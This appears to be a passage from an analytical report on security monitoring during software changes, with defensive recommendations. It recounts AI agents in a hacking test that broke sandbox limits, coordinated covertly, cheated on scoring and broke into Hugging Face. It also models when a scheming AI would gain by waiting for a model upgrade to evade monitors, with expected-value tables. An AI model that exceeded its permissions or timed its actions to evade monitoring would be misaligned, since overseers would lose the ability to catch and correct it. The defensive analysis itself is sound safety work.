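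The Cloud One breach is also an example of a change that exposed an intruder. Two of the sources said that staff discovered it during work to upgrade the platform. An upgrade creates extra noise, but engineers also examine parts of the system that people normally leave alone, so an adversary who waits for one may be acting when the system is inspected most closely.

### Fake help after an outage

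Criminals exploited the Microsoft outage in a simpler way, through phishing. On November 13, the day after the outage began, Microsoft detected emails warning that messages delayed by the outage would be deleted within 24 hours unless the recipient clicked a link, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says Phishing Emails Exploit a Real Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026). Some of the emails included the outage's real incident number. Jasmin, Armer and Kale (2026) report in *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* that the campaign targeted organizations in several industries around the world.

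The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gave criminals a better opportunity. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to its monitoring software, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

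Within about a day of the outage, criminals had registered web addresses that resembled CrowdStrike's and were posing as its support staff. One group offered a "hotfix" that gave the group remote control of the victim's computer. Its instructions were in Spanish, which suggests it was meant for customers in Latin America. A few days later, a fake repair manual carried a program that stole passwords.

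In 2024, customers needed instructions and tools from CrowdStrike, so a fake repair was easy to believe. In 2026, Microsoft repaired its own servers and customers had nothing to install, so criminals had to invent a threat to make people click. The FAA and NSA outages gave criminals even less opportunity, since no large group of outside customers was waiting for help.

In both cases, the criminals exploited users' confusion rather than an overloaded monitor. An odd message about email is much more believable the day after email has failed. These cases don't show that phishing increased overall, because the same senders would probably have used another pretext that week. A company can make the trick harder by announcing early, in one well-known place, exactly what customers need to do, even if they don't need to do anything.

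### Matching alerts to planned changes

Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. A change record provides one by listing, for each planned change, the start time, the person responsible, the machines and programs involved, and the expected new behavior.

At a company that changes its software constantly, an analyst cannot attribute an alert to a change from timing alone. If 40 changes a day happened at random times, 81% of alerts would come within an hour after a change by chance, compared with 8% if there were two changes a day. The analyst also has to check whether the alert comes from a machine that the change affected, and whether the change should cause the behavior that triggered the alert.

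In the earlier release-day example, the team can investigate 20 of 200 alerts and catches 9% of harmful acts. If the change record explains 170 of those alerts, the team can investigate two-thirds of the remaining 30. It would then catch 60% of the harmful acts that the record doesn't explain.

If the team closes every explained alert unread, it never catches a harmful act that fits an entry in the record. If it spends five of its 20 investigations on a random sample of explained alerts, it catches 45% of the harmful acts that don't fit an entry and about 3% of those that do. The sample adds little detection for the number of investigations it uses, and its main use may be to show the team when the entries match too many alerts. More precise entries would help more, because fewer harmful acts would fit them.

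Engineers must spend time writing these entries, and in an emergency they may skip them. Adversaries can also use the record to learn when anomalies are expected, if they can read it. If they can write to it, they can create an explanation for their misbehavior in advance, so a second person should approve each entry.

Making one change at a time leaves fewer explanations to consider when a problem appears. If engineers have just made three changes, the cause could be any one of them or any combination, which makes seven possibilities. Making changes one at a time is also slower, since a company that watches each change for an hour before starting the next can make only 24 a day.

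Testing changes separately also misses problems that occur only under several conditions at once. Microsoft's defect caused an outage only when maintenance, redirected traffic and peak use coincided, so testing each on its own might have found nothing.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, engineers give the new version to a small share of users and leave the rest on the old one as a comparison group. A surge of visitors or a holiday affects both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version. Comparing this week with last week can't separate the effects of the new version from those of the surge or holiday.

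Staging an upgrade also reduces the number of alerts the team must handle at once. In the first section's example, an upgrade raised alerts from 135 a day to 2,275. If only 5% of the activity moves to the new version, there are about 242 a day. The team can probably examine all of them without raising the threshold, and it can retrain the monitor on the new behavior before everyone else moves. Without retraining, alerts will still reach about 2,275 a day once the upgrade is complete.

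CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all its customers at once. If it had started with 1% of them, about 85,000 computers would have crashed before anyone stopped the release, instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised to release such updates in stages.

Anthropic already used small trial groups in 2025, but the faults still got through because its tests weren't sensitive enough to detect them. Anthropic has since built tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

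A staged release can't catch a fault that stays hidden throughout the trial. The Windows defect stayed hidden for about four months, far longer than most companies would wait before a full release. Running two versions side by side also costs money, and engineers have to maintain both. When the new version contains a security fix, the comparison group stays vulnerable until the trial ends.

### Quick reversal and urgent patches

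Reversing a recent software change can limit the damage before anyone understands the fault. If the strange activity continues afterward, engineers should suspect another cause, possibly an intruder. They should save the logs before reversing the change, because restoring a server can erase evidence.

Reversing a change also has limits. CrowdStrike reversed its update too late to help computers that had already crashed. Some changes convert stored data into a form that the old version can't read, and reversing a security patch restores the vulnerability it fixed.

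A company with an urgent patch has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a break-in. Suppose an unpatched company has a 0.5% chance each day of a break-in that costs $2 million, so a day's delay costs $10,000 on average. Suppose also that the patch has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and that a one-day trial on a few servers would prevent 80% of such outages. The trial would save $8,000 on average, which is less than the delay costs, so the company should skip it. If the daily risk of a break-in were 0.1%, the delay would cost only $2,000 and the trial would be worth running.

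A trial of an hour or two is often a good compromise, since a fault like CrowdStrike's appears almost at once. The company can sometimes also switch off the vulnerable feature during the trial. The FAA took a similar step on more than 60 other routers after its outage, disabling the function that had caused the flood.

Stopping all changes makes unusual activity easier to interpret, but it can leave known security flaws unpatched. After the discovery at Cloud One, a block on updates kept Air Force staff from applying fixes just as companies were disclosing new, serious vulnerabilities.

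## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own by running commands and reading the results.) Engineers expect odd behavior for a few days after a software release, but during a hacking test they expect behavior that looks like an attack for as long as the test runs. OpenAI's staff therefore already had a harmless explanation when they saw signs of a real attack.

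### The test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access, and had no permission to communicate with one another.

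The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared software store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

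Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and had the right to redact their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### Eight weeks of signs

OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed timeline. The times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California, where the company is based.

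| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices. |
| Saturday, June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue. |
| Saturday and Sunday, July 4–5 | Agents overload the software store, which goes down. Staff find signs of a break-in and start rebuilding it. |
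| Tuesday, July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| Wednesday, July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| Friday, July 10 | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. |
| Saturday to Monday, July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face cuts them off on Monday. |
| Thursday, July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| Sunday, July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff begin stopping the test. |
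| Monday, July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. It says so publicly the next day. |

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The information seems to have stayed with that team, though OpenAI hasn't published what the team made of it or whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May". One team knew, but the leaders who handled the outage in July were unaware of the message board.

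On June 27 the monitor raised an alert for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among the signs that OpenAI failed to act on.

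The likely reason is that the staff accepted the test as an innocent explanation, since its agents are supposed to attack things. This is an inference. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from employees, so nobody outside the company knows what the on-call staff were thinking. The staff may also not have known that agents had given themselves administrator accounts on the software store the day before, since OpenAI first mentions finding an unauthorized account on July 5.

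After the outage on July 4, staff recognized a break-in. They took the software store offline, canceled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But they treated the break-in as a security hole to close, and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containing its agents. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the message board. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new store came online.

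The security team had also failed to share information internally. Responders had come across the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders of the response on July 5 and 6 didn't know about it.

During the main intrusion, OpenAI wasn't running the most useful monitor, a set of tools that check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI used these tools on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Its list of events has no alert between July 5 and July 19.

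When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI thought it might be a victim. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The alert on July 19 concerned unusual use of accounts on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had broken into separately, so even this alert didn't reveal the connection to Hugging Face at first. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled credentials on the list because its attacker had used them, which Willison (2026) describes as a favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

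### When an attack is the assignment

After a software upgrade, a defender can stop the extra alerts by retraining the monitor on the new version's harmless behavior. That doesn't work for a hacking test, because a monitor trained on what ExploitGym agents normally do would learn to accept hacking.

In such a test, harmful behavior differs from harmless behavior mostly in its target. Suppose 5% of agents go beyond their task. (OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6%.) A monitor that looks for any attack might flag all of the 5%, but also 90% of the agents that are doing what OpenAI asked. Only about 6% of the flagged agents would have gone beyond their task. A monitor that looks for attacks on anything except the assigned target might miss 10% of the agents that go beyond their task and wrongly flag 0.5% of the others. About 90% of the agents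 it flagged would have gone beyond their task.

The responders on June 27 could have applied the same distinction by hand. ExploitGym explained why an agent would scan something, but not why it would scan OpenAI's research network. The distinction is harder to draw for a service that agents are allowed to use. The software store existed so that agents could install programs, so monitoring it would require knowing what ordinary use looked like.

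Chain-of-thought monitoring can help for a similar reason. Two agents may run nearly identical commands while one reasons about its assigned program and the other about a company unrelated to the task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and then carried on. This evidence is available only while models write down the relevant reasoning.

OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters, which would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. That reason doesn't apply to monitors that only read and report. Yet the test combined constant attack-like activity with less monitoring than many of the company's other uses of the same models.

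### Did the agents choose the weekend?

The intrusion peaked on a Saturday. The three internal alerts came on a Saturday and two Sundays, and one of the alerts fell on the Fourth of July weekend. If alerts came on random days, all three would fall on weekends only about 2% of the time. An investigator who already suspected the agents of timing their activity by the calendar could see this pattern as support.

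But the alerts show only when a monitor flagged something, and agents were active on weekdays too. They got administrator access on a Friday, kept using it throughout the following week, and caused the outage by overloading the software store. The late-May observation, made by people rather than a monitor, dates from around a Tuesday. Three alerts are also too few to establish a pattern.

The peak on July 11, a Saturday, is even weaker evidence that the agents chose when to act. About 44 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the last download in OpenAI's list, and a 44-hour period starting at a random time has a 55% chance of overlapping a weekend.

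OpenAI's own schedule also pushed activity toward the weekend. The company approved the restart on a Tuesday, and some agents ran for days. It launched more agents on Friday and Saturday, July 10 and 11, and many of them found the message board and joined in. A group that grows from midweek will often be largest at the weekend, even if its members don't intend it.

The order of events gives no sign that the agents waited for a good moment. They found working credentials on Friday at 09:41 UTC. They got the first internal data out of Hugging Face about 19 hours later and were running commands on its servers 11 and a half hours after that. Someone who waits for a good moment has to leave an opportunity unused for a while, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves may have done for six days. These agents announced each success on the message board, and hundreds joined within hours. They sometimes told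 each other to hold off, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues describe, this was usually to avoid spoiling one another's work.

The agents could almost certainly have known it was the weekend, because they checked the time so often that Wijk and colleagues used those readings to date individual actions. But the agents could know the date without knowing how many people were on call, and neither report mentions an agent that thought about staffing.

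The agents thought a lot about automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about whether people would notice the agents. This is the best evidence against deliberate timing, but it has gaps. None of the researchers' 12 transcript searches looked specifically for timing. AI models did most of the reading and made mistakes, and the evidence stops on July 13, so it doesn't cover the events of July 19.

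Waiting would also have been a poor plan, because each agent had a limited computation budget and was trying to get a passing score before it ran out. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, Saturday evening in California, a large share of the agents on the message board suddenly stopped running. Any of them that had saved an attack for Sunday would have lost the chance to carry it out. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was.

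Agents did pay attention to timing for another purpose. Their sandboxes restarted occasionally, and they thought a restart might help them cheat, so they tried to work out when the next one would come. One agent wrongly predicted a wave of restarts at 20:20 that evening, and another later built a system to log them. These models would look for a schedule when they saw some use in it, and they apparently saw none in the schedule of OpenAI's staff. Their attempts to predict restarts fall well short of showing that a model could plan around an upgrade.

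On this evidence, the agents probably didn't choose the weekend. They pursued a narrow goal as fast as they could. A scheming model that expected people to stop it would have more reason to consider who was at work.

### Did the weekend help them anyway?

Agents could have benefited from thin staffing without planning to. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 on Sunday morning in California. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

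People might have reacted sooner on a weekday, but OpenAI hasn't published its weekday response times for similar alerts, so the five and a half hours can't be compared with them. Its response on an earlier Sunday, July 5, suggests that the company could find people when it considered a problem urgent. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC that day, in the middle of a holiday weekend, and had a rebuilt software store running by 01:16.

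The longest delay, the 22 days between the alerts on June 27 and July 19, had little to do with days off. It included three full working weeks. During that time OpenAI had people on duty, had correctly traced the activity to the test, and had clear evidence of a break-in. Having more staff at work would have helped only if one of them had interpreted the evidence differently.

### New rules for alerts

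OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When the monitors detect something worrying, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

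Under those limits, staff responding to the July 19 alert would have paused the test by 13:03 UTC, even if they had used both half-hours in full. That was an hour and 40 minutes before agents began reading the stored secrets. This assumes that the alert counted as severe and that the rules covered it even though it came from a different kind of monitor.

OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. This would do the most to remove any advantage of acting at night or on weekends, as automatic disconnection does against ransomware. Stopping a test by mistake wastes only some computation and a researcher's time, so OpenAI can set a fairly low threshold for stopping one.

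OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated from the first leak of internal data, the team would have been paged by Thursday evening in California, before the weekend. The claim is plausible because the agents had been openly discussing their cheating since Wednesday.

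The test is weaker evidence of how the monitors will perform next time. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to help its monitor recognize this kind of behavior when reviewing old runs. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it partly on the incident it had learned from. OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate, which matters as much as the detection rate in a hacking test. A monitor that paged the team for one in ten agents would also have alerted them in time, but with thousands of false alarms.

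Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the test. On June 27, someone received an alert, investigated it, and decided to let the test continue. Under the new rule, staff must now pause unless they can show that the alert is false. But "false" could mean either that nothing happened or that the test explains what happened. Under the second reading, the rule would still allow the June 27 decision.

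OpenAI is writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents in separate runs. Both were visible by June 27. If the list applies during hacking tests without exception, responders won't have to judge how much hacking is normal. The company could check this by sending on-call staff a copy of the June 27 alert among their usual alerts and counting how many responders stop the test.

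## Would a scheming model wait for a model upgrade?

A model with hidden long-term goals might have reason to be patient, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Suppose an AI company uses agents to write and test its own software, and plans to replace the model behind them on a Monday. Its monitors flag departures from a baseline built on months of the old model's activity. For two weeks after the switch, the new model's harmless habits will set off many alerts, and the security team may overlook the ones that point to real harm.

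Nobody has documented a model that waited for an upgrade before misbehaving. This scenario is hypothetical, but there is evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether models could carry it out.

### Hidden goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers models that perform well in training to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. He puts the chance of this at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its own situation and went through standard training. The main argument for expecting scheming is that if good performance in training leads to power, a very wide range of goals would give a model a reason to perform well, while far fewer goals would make it perform well without scheming. But a schemer has to spend effort working out how to gain power and looking for chances to escape. That may hurt its performance, and training would then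 select against it.

Models already deceive people, but apparently to complete their assigned tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to succeed at hard tasks, or to appear to. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026. Its engineers saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and similarly concluded that these were reckless attempts to complete assigned tasks. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models' break-ins during security tests.

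OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming. The lack of such alerts is weaker evidence about a model that waits, because a waiting model would do little that the monitor could flag until it acted.

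### Knowing the date

A model's training leaves it with an outdated idea of the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely shows what the model treats as the present. Across 13 models, that year was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. Telling a model that the current year was a different one changed the year it stated 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses only 1.7% of the time. The models were small and mostly several years old, so newer ones may differ.

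A coding agent can check a clock but may not act on what it reads. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested this with invented conversations in Chinese. In one, a user books a health check for May 6, comes back on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 93.5% of cases where the question didn't give the date. Yet in 42 of 92 answers after the appointment date, a model that had checked the clock still treated the appointment as upcoming. Often the model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare.

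A defender shouldn't rely on this weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 such answers, but its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. No model made the mistake when the software stated outright that the appointment date had passed.

The date of the switch is harder to find than today's date. The company may never announce it, since some models are only for internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one such model at Anthropic that is somewhat more capable than the company's public models. An agent would have to find the date in release plans, code changes or staff messages, and then look elsewhere for who will be on duty. An agent that works on the company's software may be able to find both. But neither investigation of the July incident mentions an agent that considered staffing.

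### Sticking to a plan

A model can't wait as a person does, because it isn't running between requests. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could estimate passing time from the amount of text it produces, but has no way to do so while idle. For a model, waiting means going through session after session without committing the harmful act. It might leave a note in one session for later ones. Or it might check the date in each session and independently decide to hold back, which needs no memory.

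Holding back in every session is hard when a company runs thousands of them. If the model works through 10,000 sessions before the switch, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the plan, the plan has only a 37% chance of staying secret. Cutting the risk per session to 1 in 100,000 raises that chance to 90%.

Models are also poor at judging durations. According to *AgentTime* (2026), agents misjudge how long their own work takes even when they have timestamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) finds that agents' decisions about when to use a tool often don't match people's sense of how much time has passed. These errors would matter for an attack timed to the minute, but an upgrade period lasts days, so a model that can check the date would have plenty of room for error.

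### Expecting weaker detection

The model would also need reason to believe the monitors will work less well after the switch. It couldn't test this without risking discovery, so it would have to reason about how the monitors work and how the staff will respond. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at engineering tasks whose results are easy to check.

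That finding is from early 2026, and agents have improved since. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small group of agents running without permission, but couldn't protect it against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected such groups to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

Some evidence suggests that a new model can be harder to monitor. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview completed hidden side tasks undetected more often than its predecessor did. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to an outdated baseline, and the new model may just have been more skillful. If so, the weakness would last beyond the upgrade period, until the monitor improved, and the model would have less reason to hurry.

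### When waiting pays

Suppose a successful act is worth 1 to the model and being caught costs it c. The company detects the act 50% of the time now and 20% of the time in the upgrade period. The model reaches that period unchanged with probability s, and gets nothing if it doesn't. The two choices are then worth:

Acting now: 0.5 − 0.5c

Waiting: s × (0.8 − 0.2c)

With c = 0.25, acting now is worth 0.375 and waiting is worth 0.75s, so waiting is better only if s exceeds 0.5. With c = 1, acting now is worth nothing and waiting is worth 0.6s, so even a small chance of reaching the upgrade makes waiting better.

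| Cost of being caught | Acting now | Waiting, if sure to reach the upgrade | Waiting is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | s is above 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | s is above 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | s is above 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | s is above 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | s is above 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −0.2 | Never; the model does best to behave |

The upgrade matters most when c is between 1 and 4. In that range the model gains nothing by misbehaving at ordinary times, so the company's usual monitoring deters it, and the upgrade removes the deterrent. When c is low, the model would misbehave anyway, and the upgrade only affects when it does so.

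The chance that the company will retrain the model, cancel its project or move it to other work reduces s. If that chance is 10% each week, a model with c = 0.25 should wait no more than six weeks. The risk of a slip also reduces s. If c = 0.25, the 37% chance of keeping the secret across 10,000 sessions makes waiting worth less than acting now. If c = 1 and a slip is as bad for the model as being caught in the act, waiting is worth about −0.4, so the model would do better to drop the plan.

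The 20% chance of detection is also only the model's guess. Extra checks on the new system might instead raise it to 80%. If the model considers 20% and 80% equally likely, its expected chance of being caught is 50%, the same as now, so it gains nothing by waiting, even if it is certain to reach the upgrade.

Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to care about results far enough ahead for waiting to make sense. A model that wants gold coins over the next six months has no reason to plan for an escape that won't be possible for a year. Waiting three weeks for an upgrade requires much less patience. But a model with a modest goal may still prefer to act today. In Carlsmith's example, a model that wants at least one paperclip, and could make a dozen now, has little to gain from a small chance of making vastly more later.

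### The old model and the new one

The calculation assumes that the same model stays in use after the switch, but an upgrade normally removes the old one. If the company switches all the work over at once, s is zero for the old model. It can't use the period of weak detection and has to act before the switch, when monitoring is best fitted to its usual behavior. Acting then is still worth 0.375 if c = 0.25, but nothing if c = 1.

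The approaching switch could also lower c, because retraining or shutdown is less of a threat to a model that the company is about to retire. If c drops from 1 to 0.25 in the last week, the value of acting that week rises from 0 to 0.375. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experiments from a year earlier in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, but they suggest that the days before a switch deserve attention as well as the days after it.

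The old model might also leave the act to its successor. Carlsmith imagines three generations, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, of which only GPT-8 will be able to escape human control. GPT-6 benefits from GPT-8's escape only if GPT-8 shares its goals. That could happen if GPT-6 influences how the company trains GPT-7, and GPT-7 does the same for GPT-8, or if similar training tends to produce similar goals. Suppose each new model has a 70% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals, and would act on them if it did. The chance that the old model's goals carry over is then 70% after one upgrade and 49% after two. With c = 0.25 and a 20% chance of detection in either case, the old model would gain by leaving the act to the next model, but not by leaving it to the one after that.

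The new model is present for the whole period of weak detection, so it doesn't need to wait. But it hasn't had time to learn which alerts the staff investigate, how fast they respond or when shifts change. It might read old records, but these show how the staff treated its predecessor. The company also tests the model most when it first arrives. If a quarter of its apparent opportunities to misbehave in the first days are tests that always catch it, and it has a 20% chance of being caught on the rest, its overall chance of being caught is 40%.

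The model best placed to wait may be one that the company isn't replacing. Suppose a different model answers customers' questions, and the same team reviews its alerts. That model can learn the team's routine over months and will probably still be running after the switch. Its scores won't change, but the team will have less time for its alerts because it will also have thousands from the new coding agents to review. The company can prevent this by reserving some of the team's time for systems that aren't changing.

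### Extra scrutiny for new models

Companies examine new models more closely than old ones. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting its internal coding tools use it, the first time it had done this with a model. During that time it ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. In one, engineers replayed a week of real requests to internal coding agents and monitored how the new model handled them. They found no sign of coherent hidden goals and approved the model for internal use.

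The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored everyday use. Anthropic says the checks put too little pressure on the model in long work sessions, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures. Rare behavior is also hard to catch in a short test. If a model does something alarming once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 sessions.

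A schemer would be even harder to catch, since it would try to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Extra scrutiny of the new model therefore helps more when it continues into the model's real work. This scrutiny does little to catch misbehavior by the old model or by other models that share the same security team.

### Rules that don't need a baseline

Some monitors check each action on its own. A rule that no agent may open the customer database gives the same result whichever model is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

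Such rules limit how far an upgrade can lower the probability of detection. If they catch 30% of harmful acts under any model, that probability can't fall below 30%, however badly the other monitors perform. With c = 0.25, the model would then need an s above 0.6, instead of 0.5, for waiting to be worthwhile.

But rules catch only what someone thought to prohibit. A coding agent can do harm by putting a subtle flaw in an otherwise ordinary program. A new model may also break rules harmlessly, by doing the same work in a different order, and engineers may respond by adding exceptions. People can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected its automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use too long.

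A rule can also fail unnoticed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that a gap in one of Anthropic's automated filters related to chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months. An adversary who knew of such a long-lasting gap could use it on almost any day and would have little need to wait for an upgrade.

### Reading the records again

A company can keep records of what its agents did during the upgrade and check them again once the monitor has learned the new model's usual behavior. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, when it ran automated monitors over records of its recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its test environment to reach outside systems, but it did find that models had used mistakes in how some environments were set up.

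Suppose a second reading catches half of what the first one missed. Detection then rises from 50% to 75% for acts before the switch, and from 20% to 60% for acts during the upgrade period. How much this helps depends on whether the company can still undo the harm. With c = 1, and a model that is certain to reach the upgrade, the values are:

| | Acting now | Acting during the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
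| No second reading | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second reading, company can undo the harm | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Second reading, company can't undo the harm | −0.25 | 0.2 |

If the company can remove a hidden flaw from its code before anyone uses it, the second reading deters the model at both times. If the model has sent secrets to an outsider, late discovery can only add a penalty, and the model still benefits from misbehaving during the upgrade. A penalty after the model is retired may not deter it.

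The second reading also requires complete records. Before August, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test records afterward. If a company checks 10% of its records and catches half of the harmful acts in that sample, it finds only 5% of the acts it missed in the first reading.

### If misbehavior rises after an upgrade

A rise in misbehavior after an upgrade wouldn't show that any model had waited for the upgrade. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. Upgrades tend to cause both problems, since a new model may start without the right permissions and tools built for the old one may fail.

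Frequent upgrades would also produce coincidences. If a company upgrades its internal model every six weeks and each upgrade period lasts two weeks, a third of all incidents would fall in an upgrade period by chance. Investigators would therefore need to look for signs of planning, such as a model finding an opportunity, leaving it unused for weeks and taking it soon after an upgrade.

### Retuning before the switch

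The company can collect examples of the new model's behavior before giving it real work by replaying old requests to it. Anthropic did this to look for misbehavior, but a company could use the same method to retune its monitor. Replay works best on a copy of the company's systems. If engineers only feed the new model the recorded results of the old model's commands, those results will no longer match as soon as the new model runs a different command.

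Collecting enough examples can take a while. In the first section's upgrade example, 135 of 100,000 harmless actions a day cross the threshold. If the new model does 5% of the work, about seven of its harmless actions a day should cross a correctly set threshold. Estimating its false alarm rate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 crossings, which would take about 15 days. Replaying requests at full volume would produce that many in less than a day.

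Someone should review these examples before the monitor learns from them, because it will treat any misbehavior among them as normal from then on.

### Running both models

Keeping the old model on part of the work gives the company a comparison group if it assigns tasks to the two models at random. But it also gives the old model a chance to reach the period of weak detection. The company should label every action with the model that took it, score each model against its own baseline, and reserve enough staff time for the old model's alerts. If the old model's detection probability stays at 50% throughout, waiting is worth s × (0.5 − 0.5c), which is no more than the value of acting now whenever that value is positive.

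Moving work over gradually also avoids a single switch date that the old model could plan around. The company can withdraw the old model's permissions at a random, unannounced time during the overlap, so the model can't predict which sessions will be its last. It can also keep release plans and duty schedules out of files its agents can read, although engineers may find this inconvenient and an agent may still detect the new model's work.

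### Limiting permissions until there is a baseline

The company can make a successful act less valuable during the upgrade by restricting what agents can reach. If c = 0.25 and narrower permissions reduce the value of success from 1 to 0.4, waiting is worth at most 0.27, less than the 0.375 from acting now. With c = 1, the company has to reduce the value to 0.25 or less to remove the advantage of waiting. The limits should apply to every agent that could take advantage of the noise, including any that the company isn't replacing.

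Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold customer data or its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It did this for general security, but it would also limit what any agent could do during an upgrade. A company could at first let the new model read code and propose changes, with a person approving each change, and add permissions later.

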